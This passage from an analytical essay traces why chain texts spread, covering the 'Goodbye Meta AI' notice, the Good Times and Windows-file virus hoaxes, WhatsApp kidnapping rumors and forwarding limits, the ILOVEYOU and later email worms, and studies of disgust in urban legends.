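Their wording may partly explain why they spread. The reader of a luck letter has to believe that copying it will cause something unrelated, such as a lottery win. Posting a legal notice is itself the supposed protection, so anyone who believes the notice has an immediate reason to copy it. In another version that Snopes examined, silence counts as agreement: "He who does nothing consents." Even a reader who doubts all this may decide that posting is free and might help.

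The worry behind the 2024 notice was also reasonable. According to TechSpot, Meta had said that it would use public posts to train its AI from June 26 of that year. TechSpot also described a real way for European users to opt out, but it involved going through several menus, while posting the notice took a few seconds. The issue continued into July 2026, when Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta’s new AI option allows remixes of public IG posts* that Meta had begun letting people bring images from other users' public Instagram posts into its AI image tool.

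People who post the notice also can't easily find out that it failed, because Meta doesn't reply and nobody can see whether a particular photo went into a training set. Luck letters at least gave a number of days within which something should happen.

The notices don't need to ask for a set number of copies, because a single post may reach all of a user's friends. Nobody has published how many people saw "Goodbye Meta AI," so the fraction who shared it is unknown and could be very small, even with half a million shares.

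Moving to a new platform may have helped the notice spread despite 15 years of similar hoaxes. Malwarebytes' *Don't share the viral Instagram Meta AI "legal" post* (2024) describes it as a Facebook hoax that had moved to Instagram, where many users may not have seen the earlier versions. It usually circulated there as an image, which people could repost without retyping or pasting the text. Instagram later covered the notice with a "false information" warning and a link to a fact-check, according to Good Morning America, but by then it had been spreading for weeks.

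## False virus warnings and rumors forwarded on WhatsApp

People posted "Goodbye Meta AI" to protect their own photos. Anyone who believes a false virus warning has a decent reason to send it to everyone they know, because it seems like a way to protect them. The most famous of these warnings, about an email called "Good Times," began circulating in November 1994.

### Good Times

Early that December, people started asking CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer security team, about the warning. A CIAC bulletin (1994) reprints the copy the team received. It warns readers about a file called Goodtimes and reports a virus spreading by email on America Online, then a popular internet service. It claims the virus will erase the hard drive and advises, "If you get anything called 'Good Times', DON'T read it or download it." The warning ends, "Forward this to all your friends. It may help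 them a lot."

No such virus existed. Email programs of the time displayed a message's text without running it as a program, so reading a message could not normally start a virus. CIAC concluded that an America Online user and a university student had both sent out the warning as a hoax at about the same time.

Someone who breaks a luck chain is supposed to suffer for it. But readers of the Good Times warning could supposedly stay safe by deleting the email it described, so forwarding the warning was purely a favor to friends.

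A longer version appeared soon after the bulletin. It claimed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, had issued a warning "last Wednesday," so every copy looked a few days old no matter how long it had been circulating. CIAC (1995) checked with the FCC and confirmed that the warning was made up.

*How to Spot a Virus Hoax* (1997) reprints the long version of the warning with comments. In this version, the virus could supposedly put a computer's processor into "an nth-complexity infinite binary loop," which is meaningless, and send copies of itself to every address in the victim's saved mail. Readers who followed the instruction to "pass this along to your global mailing list" would spread the warning by hand, much as the virus supposedly spread itself.

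AT&T, Microsoft, NASA and the Department of Defense were among the organizations that reportedly fell for the Good Times hoax (Jones, *Good Times Virus Hoax Mini FAQ*, 1996). People also faxed the warning between branch offices, and radio stations reported it as news (CircleID, *Remembering the Good Times*, 2010).

One copy of the Good Times warning from February 1996 still has the headers that show its route. Louis Numkin posted it to a security mailing list from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three employees had asked about it within a month (*hoax raises head again*, 1996). The warning had left a NASA address on the afternoon of February 6. Nearly two days later, at 11:08 a.m., it reached an employee of Multimax, who sent it to "All Employees Nationwide" 17 minutes later. At 11:32 one of them forwarded it to somebody outside the company, adding "Better be careful," and at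 1:30 p.m. that person sent it to the commission.

The last three steps took less than two and a half hours, while a luck letter took about a week for a single step. By the time the warning reached the commission, it had a NASA address and a company-wide announcement attached, which made it look more authoritative, although nobody in the chain seems to have checked it.

This copy was also missing some words. Other copies have the sentence "It will then proceed to trash the computer it is running on," but this one has a gap between "It" and "the computer." Someone retyping the warning would probably have repaired the sentence, but people can forward a message without understanding it.

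Several observers described the Good Times warning as a kind of virus. After Eugene Koh (1994) told readers of the *Harvard Crimson* that Good Times couldn't hurt them, a student named Derrick Bass replied that Koh had missed the point. Bass said the message was the virus, but "instead of infecting computers, it infected minds." In Britain, *The Independent* printed the warning as fact after receiving three copies in two days. A week later, James admitted the mistake in *A hoax in the post* and called the message "a virus in itself."

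The comparison works well for the copying. But a computer virus doesn't have to persuade anybody, and Good Times did.

### Why people believed it

CIAC thought the warning spread so widely mainly because it seemed to come true. Many people had received a message with "Good Times" in the subject line, deleted it unread, concluded that they had narrowly escaped the virus, and told others about it.

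Many of these messages were probably copies of the warning itself, which, according to CircleID, often had "Good Times" as its subject line. Someone who had heard about the virus from a colleague and then received the written warning would have seen the email they had been told to fear. If they deleted it unread, they would not have learned that it was only the warning.

A related rumor concerned emails with the subject "xxx-1." One man who received an empty email with that subject checked his computer for the first time in months and found a virus. That kind of virus could not have come by email, but he blamed the message and spread the alert.

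*Hoaxes & Hypes* (Gordon, Ford and Wells, 1997) suggests that people pass on false virus warnings because they trust authorities, enjoy sharing exciting news, and feel more important when they are the one to alert the group. These are sensible suggestions from people who worked on computer viruses, but they rest on six examples of successful hoaxes and fads, one of them the Tickle Me Elmo doll. The paper includes no warnings that quoted an authority but failed to spread, which would be just as informative.

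The first version of the Good Times warning was all over the internet by December 1994, although it had no named authority and no technical jargon. The longer version had both, which may have helped it spread, especially among readers who had seen CIAC's denial, but a virus warning could clearly spread without them. Both versions described an urgent danger, gave a simple way to avoid it and appealed to readers to help their friends.

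Later hoaxes kept this pattern and much of the wording. The "Deeyenda" warning of 1996 begins almost exactly like one version of Good Times, with the name changed. In both, "some miscreant" is sending the email "nationwide." *How to Spot a Virus Hoax* notes that "miscreant" is oddly common in hoaxes. Most likely, somebody wrote it once and other people adapted the text. The Deeyenda warning also cites researchers at Princeton as well as the FCC.

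Another hoax warned of a "Penpal" virus. Somebody left out the second "p", and a warning about the "Penal" virus began to spread separately. The misspelling didn't harm the hoax, because there was no real virus whose name a reader could look up.

### Hoaxes that told readers to delete a file

The Good Times hoax warned people about an email they might never receive. In 2001, a new kind of hoax told people to search their own computers for a file called sulfnbk.exe, which it said contained a dangerous virus. The file was a harmless part of Windows, so people who looked for it found it. *CyberWatch Column* reports that thousands of people deleted the file and then sent the message to their friends.

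A 2002 version targeted jdbgmgr.exe, a Windows file used with the Java programming language. Its icon was a teddy bear, which looked out of place among system files and probably made the story more convincing. The message also said that the antivirus programs McAfee and Norton did not detect the virus, which was true because no virus existed.

The search seemed to test the warning but could not have failed. Suppose that Ruth thinks there is one chance in ten that the warning is true. She will find the file if it is true, and she will also find it if it is false, because it comes with Windows. Finding it should therefore leave her estimate at one in ten. But suppose that she assumes only one clean computer in 100 would have a file with such a strange name. Her estimate then becomes

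0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.92

and she is now almost sure that her computer is infected. The reasoning is sound. Her only mistake is about how common the file is, and most people had no reason to know that.

Readers of the file hoax could find its evidence within a minute, before they had decided whether to forward the message, whereas readers of a luck letter have to wait several days for luck that may never arrive. Finding the file also made forwarding seem more urgent, since people who believed they had caught a virus would naturally worry about having given it to their friends.

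The reader did the damage that a real virus would have done, although deleting jdbgmgr.exe did little harm. Only programmers using an old Microsoft tool for Java needed the file. Everyone else could delete it without noticing any difference, so nothing alerted them to their mistake.

### Whether corrections spread too

People began debunking Good Times almost at once. On December 5, 1994, someone posted the warning to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, admitting in the subject line that it might not be authentic but adding "Better safe etc." Karyn Pichnarczyk (1994) of CIAC replied "NOT better safe" within five hours.

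CIAC's bulletin came out the next day, and by December 7 people were forwarding it much as others had forwarded the hoax. Chesnut (1994), at the National Cancer Institute, sent it to a list for people who managed Sun computers. Kisner (1994), at Cornell, posted a copy that came from a university library's technical staff to a list for scholars of India. An email chain published by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, includes a message from someone who had first phoned CIAC to check that the bulletin was real. CIAC told the caller that the rumor had gone around the world in less than three days.

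So a correction can spread by the same route as a hoax, and this one had some of the same advantages, since it came from an official body and let people feel useful. Jones's short FAQ made further use of these advantages by asking readers to show it to anyone who repeated the hoax. It was also short enough to fax and could be copied freely as long as nobody changed the text.

Getting a correction to everyone who saw the hoax is harder. PCERT's *"Good Times" Virus Hoax Circulating Again* (1995), from the computer emergency team at Purdue University, asked readers to send the advisory to anyone who had sent them the warning. If Ruth warns 20 friends and one of them sends her the advisory, she learns the truth, but the other 19 don't unless she writes to them again. Mailing lists were an exception, because a single reply went to everyone who had seen the original message.

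AUSCERT's *"Good Times" Virus HOAX returns* (1995), an Australian advisory, advised against putting "good times" in the subject line of corrections, since anyone who believed the hoax would delete the message unread.

The hoax was widespread again by April 1995 and returned that October. Purdue's team thought that many people had missed or forgotten the first corrections. Many newcomers were also joining the internet, and they had not seen the earlier warnings. Even people who had been online for years could be fooled. In December 1995, a year after CIAC's bulletin, the long-running academic mailing list Humanist sent out the hoax warning. Tauber and Burday (1995), in *no good times (or, the meta-virus strikes again)*, were among the many readers who wrote to correct it.

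Nobody counted copies of the hoax or the corrections, so it is impossible to say how much longer or more widely Good Times would have spread without the corrections. Gordon and colleagues judged that the habit of checking claims had replicated less successfully than the hoaxes it was meant to stop. They recommended that companies have a single person evaluate all virus warnings. If employees send a warning only to that person, who discards it, the chain ends even if all the employees believe it.

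Other people tried to make the correction more like the hoax. The *"Chain Letters" Archive* of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, includes a parody intended to inoculate readers against the "Internet Gullibility Virus". Its text includes a request to send copies to anyone who forwards the reader a hoax.

### Killings in India and limits on forwarding

In 2018, false rumors about child kidnappers circulated on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than two dozen innocent people, according to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025). Like a virus warning, a rumor about kidnappers gives people who believe it an urgent reason to alert others. People could also pass on such rumors in conversation, so it is hard to know how many of the deaths to attribute to WhatsApp.

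WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them. The company therefore couldn't search for rumors and delete them, but it could make all messages harder to forward. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test that limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at once, compared with 20 elsewhere. In January 2019 the company extended the five-chat limit worldwide. In April 2020 it began limiting users to forwarding a message to one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a chain of five or more chats.

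These limits lower the reproduction number by reducing how many copies each host sends. They have less effect on the share of recipients who forward the message. A chat can be a group, and in 2019 a group could have up to 256 members, so a message forwarded to five chats could reach more than 1,200 people.

Suppose everyone who forwards a message sends it to as many groups as the limit allows, and each group has 100 members who haven't seen it. (The median group studied by Liu and colleagues had 104 members.) The table shows the reproduction number and the first generation with at least a million recipients. Generation one is everyone who gets the message directly from the person who started it.

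| Chats allowed | Reproduction number if 2% forward | Generations to a million | Reproduction number if 0.5% forward | Generations to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 0.5 | Never |

Lowering the limit from 20 chats to five slows both messages without stopping them. A limit of one chat stops the less persuasive message, but the other still reaches a million people, much later. The real numbers would be lower, because friends belong to the same groups and few people forward anything to 20 chats. But the limits apply to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again.

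WhatsApp reported in April 2020 that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards worldwide by 25%, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. If the reduction applied equally to every message, a reproduction number of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and the message would die out, but a reproduction number of 4 would fall only to 3 and the message would keep spreading.

After introducing the one-chat limit, WhatsApp reported a 70% drop in messages forwarded at least five times. Infopackets' *WhatsApp Claims Fake News Success* points out that the company had also begun marking these messages with an icon, which may have made people more skeptical, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. WhatsApp had also introduced the limit after a surge in forwarding early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of that surge might have subsided anyway.

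### Independent evidence on the limits

Before the one-chat limit existed, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect of earlier forwarding limits in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections and recorded their members. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. Each simulated message started with one user. Everyone in a group that received it became "exposed," and in each round an exposed user had a fixed chance of forwarding it to other groups, up to the limit.

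The researchers compared forwarding limits of five, 20 and 256 chats. Lower limits slowed the message about tenfold, or up to a hundredfold according to the paper's conclusions, but it still reached the whole network.

This result is partly built into the model, which assumes that exposed users never lose interest. Someone who doesn't forward the message in one round may do so in any later round, so given enough time, almost everybody forwards it. In such a model, a limit on forwarding can delay the spread of a message but is unlikely to stop it.

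A second version of the simulation is more informative because the message expires after a set number of rounds. With a limit of five chats and a 10% chance of forwarding, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users. Messages that expired sooner reached fewer, so in this version a delay can prevent some people from ever seeing the message. In the real groups, 80% of the images that appeared more than once stopped appearing within two days. That may still be long enough for a slowed message to spread widely, since the simulated message reached 60% of users in 200 minutes when the researchers used the real gaps between posts in India. Some of those gaps were short, apparently because of automated posting.

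A delay could also give fact-checkers time to respond, but people often keep sharing stories that fact-checkers have debunked. Reis, Melo and colleagues found in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) that a significant portion of the misinformation in Brazilian and Indian public groups appeared there after it had been debunked. They proposed that WhatsApp flag such content without breaking its encryption. However, *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) describes a study by Pasquetto and colleagues in which people often reshared corrections they had received from someone close to them.

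The limits also depend on WhatsApp recognizing that a message has been forwarded many times. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from Brazilian political groups. When WhatsApp had flagged an image or other item as "forwarded many times," 59% of the duplicates lacked the flag. Users could easily get around the restrictions. If the company's reported 70% drop relied on the same count of forwards, some of the drop may reflect people sharing the same material in ways WhatsApp didn't count.

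Liu and colleagues studied more recent and more private data. Between October 2023 and June 2024, when all the limits were in force, they collected messages from 5,953 groups with the consent of about 3,500 participants in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Of the roughly 1.16 million messages recorded as forwards, 74,037, or about 6%, had been forwarded at least five times.

The researchers estimated that a group passing on a piece of misinformation passed it to 3.7 other groups on average, compared with 3.5 for harmless messages that people had also forwarded many times. The 3.7 figure is not a reproduction number, because the researchers left out messages that appeared in only one group and chose the misinformation from messages that had already spread widely. The average also excludes groups where a message stopped, and the model's chains end after about five steps.

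The estimate also depends on what share of all groups the researchers assumed they had seen. They assumed 2%, which gives 3.7 groups, but 1% would give 4.2 and 5% would give 3.1. None of these figures measures the effect of the limits, because the data begin five years after WhatsApp introduced the first one.

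## ILOVEYOU and the email worms that needed a click

A false virus warning spread only when its readers chose to forward it, whereas an email worm needed only a click on an attachment. A program then mailed out copies, often before the recipient noticed anything wrong. The message that came with the attachment used social engineering, which means deceiving a person into taking a harmful action.

### Two forerunners

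In December 1987 a German student sent some friends a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen, according to Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999). The program also looked for a list of the user's contacts and sent itself to everyone on it. Anybody who inspected the file before running it found a friendly note, which Sophos (2022) reprints: "browsing this file is no fun at all just type CHRISTMAS".

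The tree did appear, as the note had promised, so users had little reason to be suspicious. On December 11 the program spread widely through IBM's internal network, where the extra traffic slowed email until staff trapped the file later that day. An IBM spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?* called it "an inconvenience, really."

Melissa appeared on Friday, March 26, 1999, in a Word document attached to an email. The subject line was "Important Message From", followed by the name of the person whose computer had sent it. CERT/CC (1999), a computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded the body of the email: "Here is that document you asked for ... don't show anyone else ;-)". If the recipient opened the document and Word allowed macros (small programs stored inside documents), Melissa mailed the document to the first 50 entries in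 each Outlook address book. An entry could be a mailing list, so the email could reach far more than 50 people.

Melissa's request to keep the document private would have stopped a chain letter from spreading at once. Yet by late May Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organizations, according to a CERT/CC FAQ (1999). The hint of a secret may well have helped, because it gave people a reason to open the document.

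### What the words did and what the code did

On Thursday, May 4, 2000, people in Asia began receiving emails with the subject "ILOVEYOU". The message was a single sentence, "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me." The attachment's full name was LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ending "vbs" marked it as a script, a small program that Windows would run if the user double-clicked it. But Windows normally hid the endings of file types it recognized, so many people saw a name that ended in "TXT", the usual sign of a harmless text file.

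The program then tried to send a copy to every entry in all of the recipient's Outlook address books, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the auditing office of the US Congress. It also tried to overwrite picture, video and music files with copies of itself, to spread through a chat program and to install software that stole passwords.

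The text only had to get the recipient to double-click the attachment. The code then chose the recipients, wrote the emails and attached the file. ILOVEYOU therefore had almost none of the parts of a chain letter that Dundes lists. It contained no request for copies, no deadline and no threat against anyone who ignored it, because the recipient did none of the copying. (Worms built from prompts, by contrast, put the instructions for copying back into the text.) The program also reproduced the message exactly every time, so there was no tired typist to turn "life" into "wife."

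A worm's reproduction number is the number of addresses mailed per opener times the share of recipients who open the attachment. With Melissa's limit of 50 addresses, one recipient in 50 had to open the document for the worm to keep going. ILOVEYOU had no limit, so if an office worker had 300 addresses, one opener among the 300 was enough. GAO gives the lack of a limit as one reason ILOVEYOU spread so much faster than Melissa, along with its arrival in the middle of the working week. Melissa had come out on a Friday afternoon.

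Roughly one in four people who received the ILOVEYOU worm opened the attachment, judging by a poll in Pew Research Center's *The Love Bug* (2000). Of 357 American email users interviewed between May 5 and 14, about 15% had received the worm and 4% had opened the file (4 ÷ 15 = 27%). At that rate, the outbreak would grow if each opener had just four contacts who hadn't yet seen the worm, since 4 × 0.27 = 1.08.

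The estimate is uncertain because it rests on about 54 recipients, of whom about 14 opened the file. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 15% to 40%. Many people also received several copies, so the share of emails opened was lower than the share of people who opened one. Still, the compliance rate in VanArsdale's luck-letter example was only 5%, and complying meant making 20 copies.

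### Why people in offices opened it

The email usually came from somebody the recipient knew, because the program took its addresses from people's contact lists. "It played off people's level of trust," the marketing professor Eric Bradlow said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Three Marketing Lessons from the Love Bug*. The worm's author didn't have to imitate a friend, because the worm sent the email from the friend's account.

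The subject line was also hard to interpret. A declaration of love from a colleague could be sincere, a joke or a mistake, and opening the attachment seemed a quick way to find out. Grossman, who covered the outbreak for Time and lost files to the worm himself, interviewed several victims. Shufiyan Shukur, an editor in Malaysia, received the email from a friend in Hong Kong who liked practical jokes. He suspected another joke and opened the attachment anyway. His company's security staff sent out a warning 20 minutes later.

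Another victim's account suggests that the subject line sometimes had little effect. Anne Guepiere, who worked in Hong Kong, said she opened the attachment without reading the "ILOVEYOU" part. Many office workers open attachments all day and may look only for a familiar sender's name.

An odd message can also make people suspicious. GAO found that many of the emails reached the Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice and a Treasury bureau, but few people there ran the attachment because staff tended to distrust unexpected messages. The head of a technology trade association, quoted in E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Mobilizes Against Future Viruses*, thought common sense should have stopped anyone from opening such an email at work.

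Early in 2001 the research firm IDC asked email users in Britain which subject lines they would open if the message seemed to come from someone they knew. Pinsent Masons' *Love Bug survey raises security doubts* gives the results:

| Subject line | Share who would open the email |
|---|---|
| Great joke | 54% |
| Look at this | 50% |
| Re: Message | 46% |
| No title | 40% |
| Special Offer | 39% |
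| I love you (on Valentine's Day) | 37% |

Slightly more respondents said they would open an email with no title than one titled "I love you", which suggests that the sender's name accounted for much of their willingness. But the 37% for "I love you" came after nine months of bad publicity about that title. The respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and opening an email is not the same as running its attachment. *Lasting love* (2001) names the survey's sponsor as MessageLabs, which sold protection against email viruses and had an interest in alarming results.

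### Copycats with new subject lines

By Thursday night people had begun releasing edited versions of the worm. CERT/CC (2000) describes one with the subject "fwd: Joke", an attachment named "Very Funny" and no message. Another was disguised as a receipt for a Mother's Day order, just over a week before the holiday. Grossman also mentions one in Lithuanian. A version headed "VIRUS ALERT!!!" appealed to the same wish for protection as the false virus warnings. GAO considered it more dangerous than the original because it could overwrite files that Windows needed. The Defense Department had identified at least 14 versions by the time of GAO's testimony. Two weeks after the outbreak, Insurance Journal (2000) reported a count of 29 from the antivirus company Symantec.

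The copycat versions of the worm spread without mentioning love. The joke version relied on curiosity and the sender's name. The Mother's Day version probably worried some people into opening it, since a person who gets a receipt for something they never bought will want to see what it was. Nobody published counts of how many recipients opened each version, so we can't tell which wording worked best.

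Such counts would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a new subject line helped the worm spread in two ways. It could fool people who had learned to avoid "ILOVEYOU," and it got past email filters that deleted messages with that phrase in the subject. Some government agencies found that their filters were also deleting warnings that mentioned the worm by name, much as readers who believed in the Good Times virus might have deleted corrections with "good times" in the subject line.

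Readers changed luck letters while copying them, but all the new wording in ILOVEYOU's variants came from people who deliberately edited the program. Later that May, another worm changed its own subject line by inserting a file name from the victim's recent documents, so a filter could no longer look for one fixed phrase.

### How far it spread

By 6 p.m. on May 4, CERT/CC had received more than 400 reports covering over 420,000 computers. By May 8, the total was above 500,000 computers. These are minimum figures because they include only organizations that reported. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages by May 10, compared with 750,000 messages during the Melissa outbreak.

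The worm spread west as people arrived at work and checked their email, and official warnings lagged behind it. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center heard about the worm at 5:45 a.m. Eastern time, spent about two hours trying to confirm the report, and posted an alert at 11 a.m. Of the 20 federal agencies that GAO interviewed, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users.

Some of the press figures are hard to believe. Grossman reported that the worm had disabled as many as 70% of the computers in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and Knowledge at Wharton gave a similar percentage for email services. Pew's poll, however, found that only 4% of American email users had opened the worm. The claim that it reached about 70% of American companies within ten hours is easier to accept, because a company may have counted as affected if one employee opened the file.

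### What it cost

The best-known estimate of the damage, $10 billion, came from Computer Economics, a research firm in California. Ruston (2000), in *Computer Virus Impact*, quotes the firm's analyst Samir Bhavnani on how it arrived at the figure. About 45 million people had received the email, about half of them had suffered a significant delay, and the median cost was $100 per user. Those numbers give

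45 million × 0.5 × $100 = $2.25 billion

which is close to what the firm said the worm had cost on its first day. The rest of the $10 billion was a forecast for the following week. The firm soon lowered its total to about $8.7 billion, as E-Commerce Times reported.

Other estimates were just as uncertain. *Businesses Not Homes Hit Hardest by Virus* (Olavsrud, 2000) gave a range of $2.5 billion to $5 billion. An earlier article in Insurance Journal (2000) mentioned $15 billion, including lost business and possible lawsuits. GAO reported initial estimates of $100 million to more than $10 billion and said it had no basis for choosing among them.

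Most of the money in these estimates is the assumed value of employees' time, and the records that GAO collected show how much recovery time varied. The Department of Labor needed over 2,800 hours of work to recover, while the Veterans Health Administration, with its 7 million messages, needed about 240. At $50 an hour, those efforts would have cost $140,000 and $12,000. Neither figure includes the time of workers waiting for their email to come back, but people without email can often do other work. A congressman's press secretary who had set off the worm spent the rest of the day faxing press releases by hand. Pew found that a normal share of Americans went online for email on May 4.

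Leyden, writing for The Register, later asked Computer Economics about its estimate of $13.2 billion for all virus damage in 2001. The firm's Michael Erbschloe said the figure was "not an audit" but "accurate," and declined to say how accurate. In *Lies, damn lies and computer virus costs*, Garfink and Landesman found published totals for 2003 of $147 million, $15 billion and $55 billion. The ILOVEYOU estimates support little more than the claim that the worm was expensive.

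### How address books shaped the spread

An email worm uses whatever addresses it finds, whereas a person who sends a luck letter chooses the recipients, so the worm's spread depends on who is in whose address book. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped these connections at a large university. They kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days and linked each one to every other user in that person's address book. A link could run in just one direction, because Ann can have Paul's address without Paul having hers, and only 23% of the links ran both ways.

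The researchers could find address books for about a quarter of the users. These contained an average of 12.45 other users, or 3.38 per user across the whole network. If 27% of recipients open the attachment, the reproduction number seems to be 3.38 × 0.27 = 0.91, and the worm should die out.

Newman and colleagues found that people with large address books also tended to be in many other people's address books. A worm therefore reaches them more often than it reaches others, so the average user is the wrong basis for estimating its spread.

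An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 people in a company of 1,000 have 34 addresses each and the other 900 have none, for an average of 3.4. If half of the entries are for those 100 people, half of the worm's emails go to someone with 34 addresses. The average recipient then has 17 addresses, and the reproduction number starts at 17 × 0.27 ≈ 4.6.

Even if everyone opened the attachment, as the researchers pessimistically assumed, an outbreak could reach only about 9,100 users, or 54% of the network. Most of the rest had no address book and weren't in anyone else's. Protecting more randomly chosen users shrank the largest possible outbreak very slowly, but protecting the roughly 10% of users with the largest address books was enough to make it negligible.

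In the invented company, for example, protecting the 100 people with address books leaves nobody who can pass the worm on, while protecting 100 people chosen at random would cover only about ten of those 100.

The map left out some important routes. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* points out that it ignored mailing lists, through which one email can reach a whole department. Most worms also collected addresses from places on the computer other than the address book. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* contrasts ILOVEYOU with a later worm, Klez, which spread among people who had recently exchanged email. A defense that chooses whom to protect by the size of their address books might choose the wrong people for a worm like Klez.

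### The author, the law and the patch

Investigators traced ILOVEYOU to Manila within days. They suspected Onel de Guzman, a computer student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. Under American law, the worm's author could have faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Grossman. The Philippines had no law against releasing a malicious program, so prosecutors tried to use a law about credit cards and similar devices. They dropped the case in August 2000.

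The Philippines' Electronic Commerce Act made hacking and releasing viruses crimes, but it took effect in June and could not apply to the release of ILOVEYOU in May.

In an interview published in 2020, de Guzman admitted to the journalist Geoff White that he had written the worm. He said he had wanted other people's passwords so that he could get online for free, and that he chose the title because he thought many people wanted love. People who wrote successful self-propagating texts have rarely explained their wording, and nobody ever found the person who wrote Send-a-Dime. De Guzman's explanation is good evidence of what he intended, but he knew no more than anyone else about why strangers clicked.

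Microsoft responded within weeks with an Outlook update that, for people who installed it, reduced both parts of a worm's reproduction number. It blocked attachments that could run as programs, so fewer people could open one. It also made Outlook ask for permission before another program could read the address book or send email, so a worm could no longer mail hundreds of copies unnoticed.

Some companies went further. Owens Corning, an Ohio manufacturer, began blocking script files after ILOVEYOU and eventually blocked all attachments except plain text, according to eWeek's *Admins*. When the next famous worm arrived, the company's filters blocked more than 500 copies and none of its computers was infected.

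### New disguises

The Anna Kournikova worm of February 2001 promised a photograph of the tennis player. It used the same file-name trick as ILOVEYOU, except that the visible part now looked like the name of a picture. Its author, a young Dutchman, built it with a ready-made worm kit. The lure had changed from a personal message to a celebrity, but recipients still had to be curious enough to open the attachment.

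Other worms made the attachment seem more ordinary. One that appeared in late 2000 posed as an electronic Christmas card, as the German student's program had done 13 years earlier. Another, Hybris, sent a copy of itself to the same person right after the user sent them an email, so the recipient could easily take it for an attachment the sender had forgotten to include.

The Mydoom worm of January 2004 often arrived in an email that looked like a notice of failed delivery. Its subject lines included "Mail Transaction Failed," and the body gave a short technical explanation of why the message had come as an attachment. Real notices often include the undelivered email, so someone at work might well open the attachment to find out which of their messages had failed.

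Mydoom's disguise as a delivery notice also suited the way it found victims. It searched the files on an infected computer for addresses and put a false sender on its emails, so many recipients had never heard of the owner of the computer that sent them. Many would have been suspicious of a love letter from a stranger, but people expect a delivery notice to come from a machine.

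## Which features of a message make people pass it on

The table compares eight of the texts described so far. Its threat and promise columns cover only what supposedly happens to readers who do or don't copy the text. Good Times, for example, described a danger but didn't threaten readers who didn't pass the warning on.

| Text | Asks for copies | Threat | Promise | Borrowed authority | Known sender | Supposed benefit to others | Seems to come true | Cost of copying |
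|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-Lottery luck letter | Yes | Yes | Luck | A missionary | Seldom | Yes | Yes | 20 copies and stamps |
| Send-a-Dime | Yes | Rarely | Money | No | Usually | Yes | For a few | Five copies, six stamps, a dime |
| Iraq petition | Yes | No | No | Signers' names | Usually | Yes | No | A minute or so |
| Health care status update | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Seconds |
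| "Goodbye Meta AI" | Yes | Yes | Protection | An attorney | Usually | No | No | Seconds |
| Good Times | Yes | No | No | In later versions | Usually | Yes | Yes | Seconds |
| Windows file hoaxes | Yes | No | No | No | Usually | Yes | Yes | Seconds |
| ILOVEYOU | No | No | No | No | Usually | No | No | None |

All seven texts that relied on people to copy them contained a request for copies. This partly reflects how the texts were selected, because VanArsdale's definition of a chain letter requires such a request, and Adamic and colleagues collected only status updates that contained one. People also repeat rumors and urban legends that contain no request.

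Most of the texts came from someone the recipient knew. The main exception is the luck letter after 1978, when senders stopped listing their names and almost never put a return address on the envelope. Five of the eight texts contained no threat, so a text can spread without one.

The two texts that were hardest to copy both offered the copier a personal reward. Several of the easy ones offered only a chance to help friends or a cause. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on eight texts, all of which are in the table because they spread.

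### Disgusting stories

Urban legends don't include a request to pass them on, so people must repeat them for some other reason. In *Emotional Selection*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) proposed that people favor stories that arouse the same strong emotion in almost everyone. They tested disgust because it is less obvious that people would want to share it than joy or fear.

In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends, 76 of which involved something disgusting. Each student read 16 and rated, on seven-point scales, the emotions each one aroused, how plausible it was and how willing they would be to pass it on. With the other ratings held equal, a legend that was 1.5 points more disgusting scored about 0.2 points higher on willingness. This effect is small, and interest and plausibility mattered more. Including practical advice or a moral made no clear difference.

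Real legends differ in many ways at once, so the researchers next wrote mild, medium and strong versions of 12 of them. In a story about a dead rat in a soda bottle, for instance, a man notices the smell and drinks nothing, drinks some of the soda, or swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust. They rated their willingness to pass the stories on 0.71 points higher for the strong versions than for the mild ones, and the strong version did better in 10 of the 12 stories. The medium versions did no better than the mild ones.

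Both studies measured only what students said they would do. To better estimate how widely legends actually circulated, Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of the 76 disgusting legends. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with bodily fluids or with rats, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. The sites' editors were looking for widespread legends, but they may also have preferred lurid ones or copied from each other, so the count is an imperfect measure of how many people told a story.

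Anger may work in much the same way. During the Detroit race riot of 1943, Black and white residents spread nearly identical rumors that the other group had thrown a baby from a bridge. According to one account that Heath and colleagues quote, the white version was first about a rape, then about a rape and murder, and people added the baby later. Attraction, selection or both may have made the rumor more enraging.

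### What people remember

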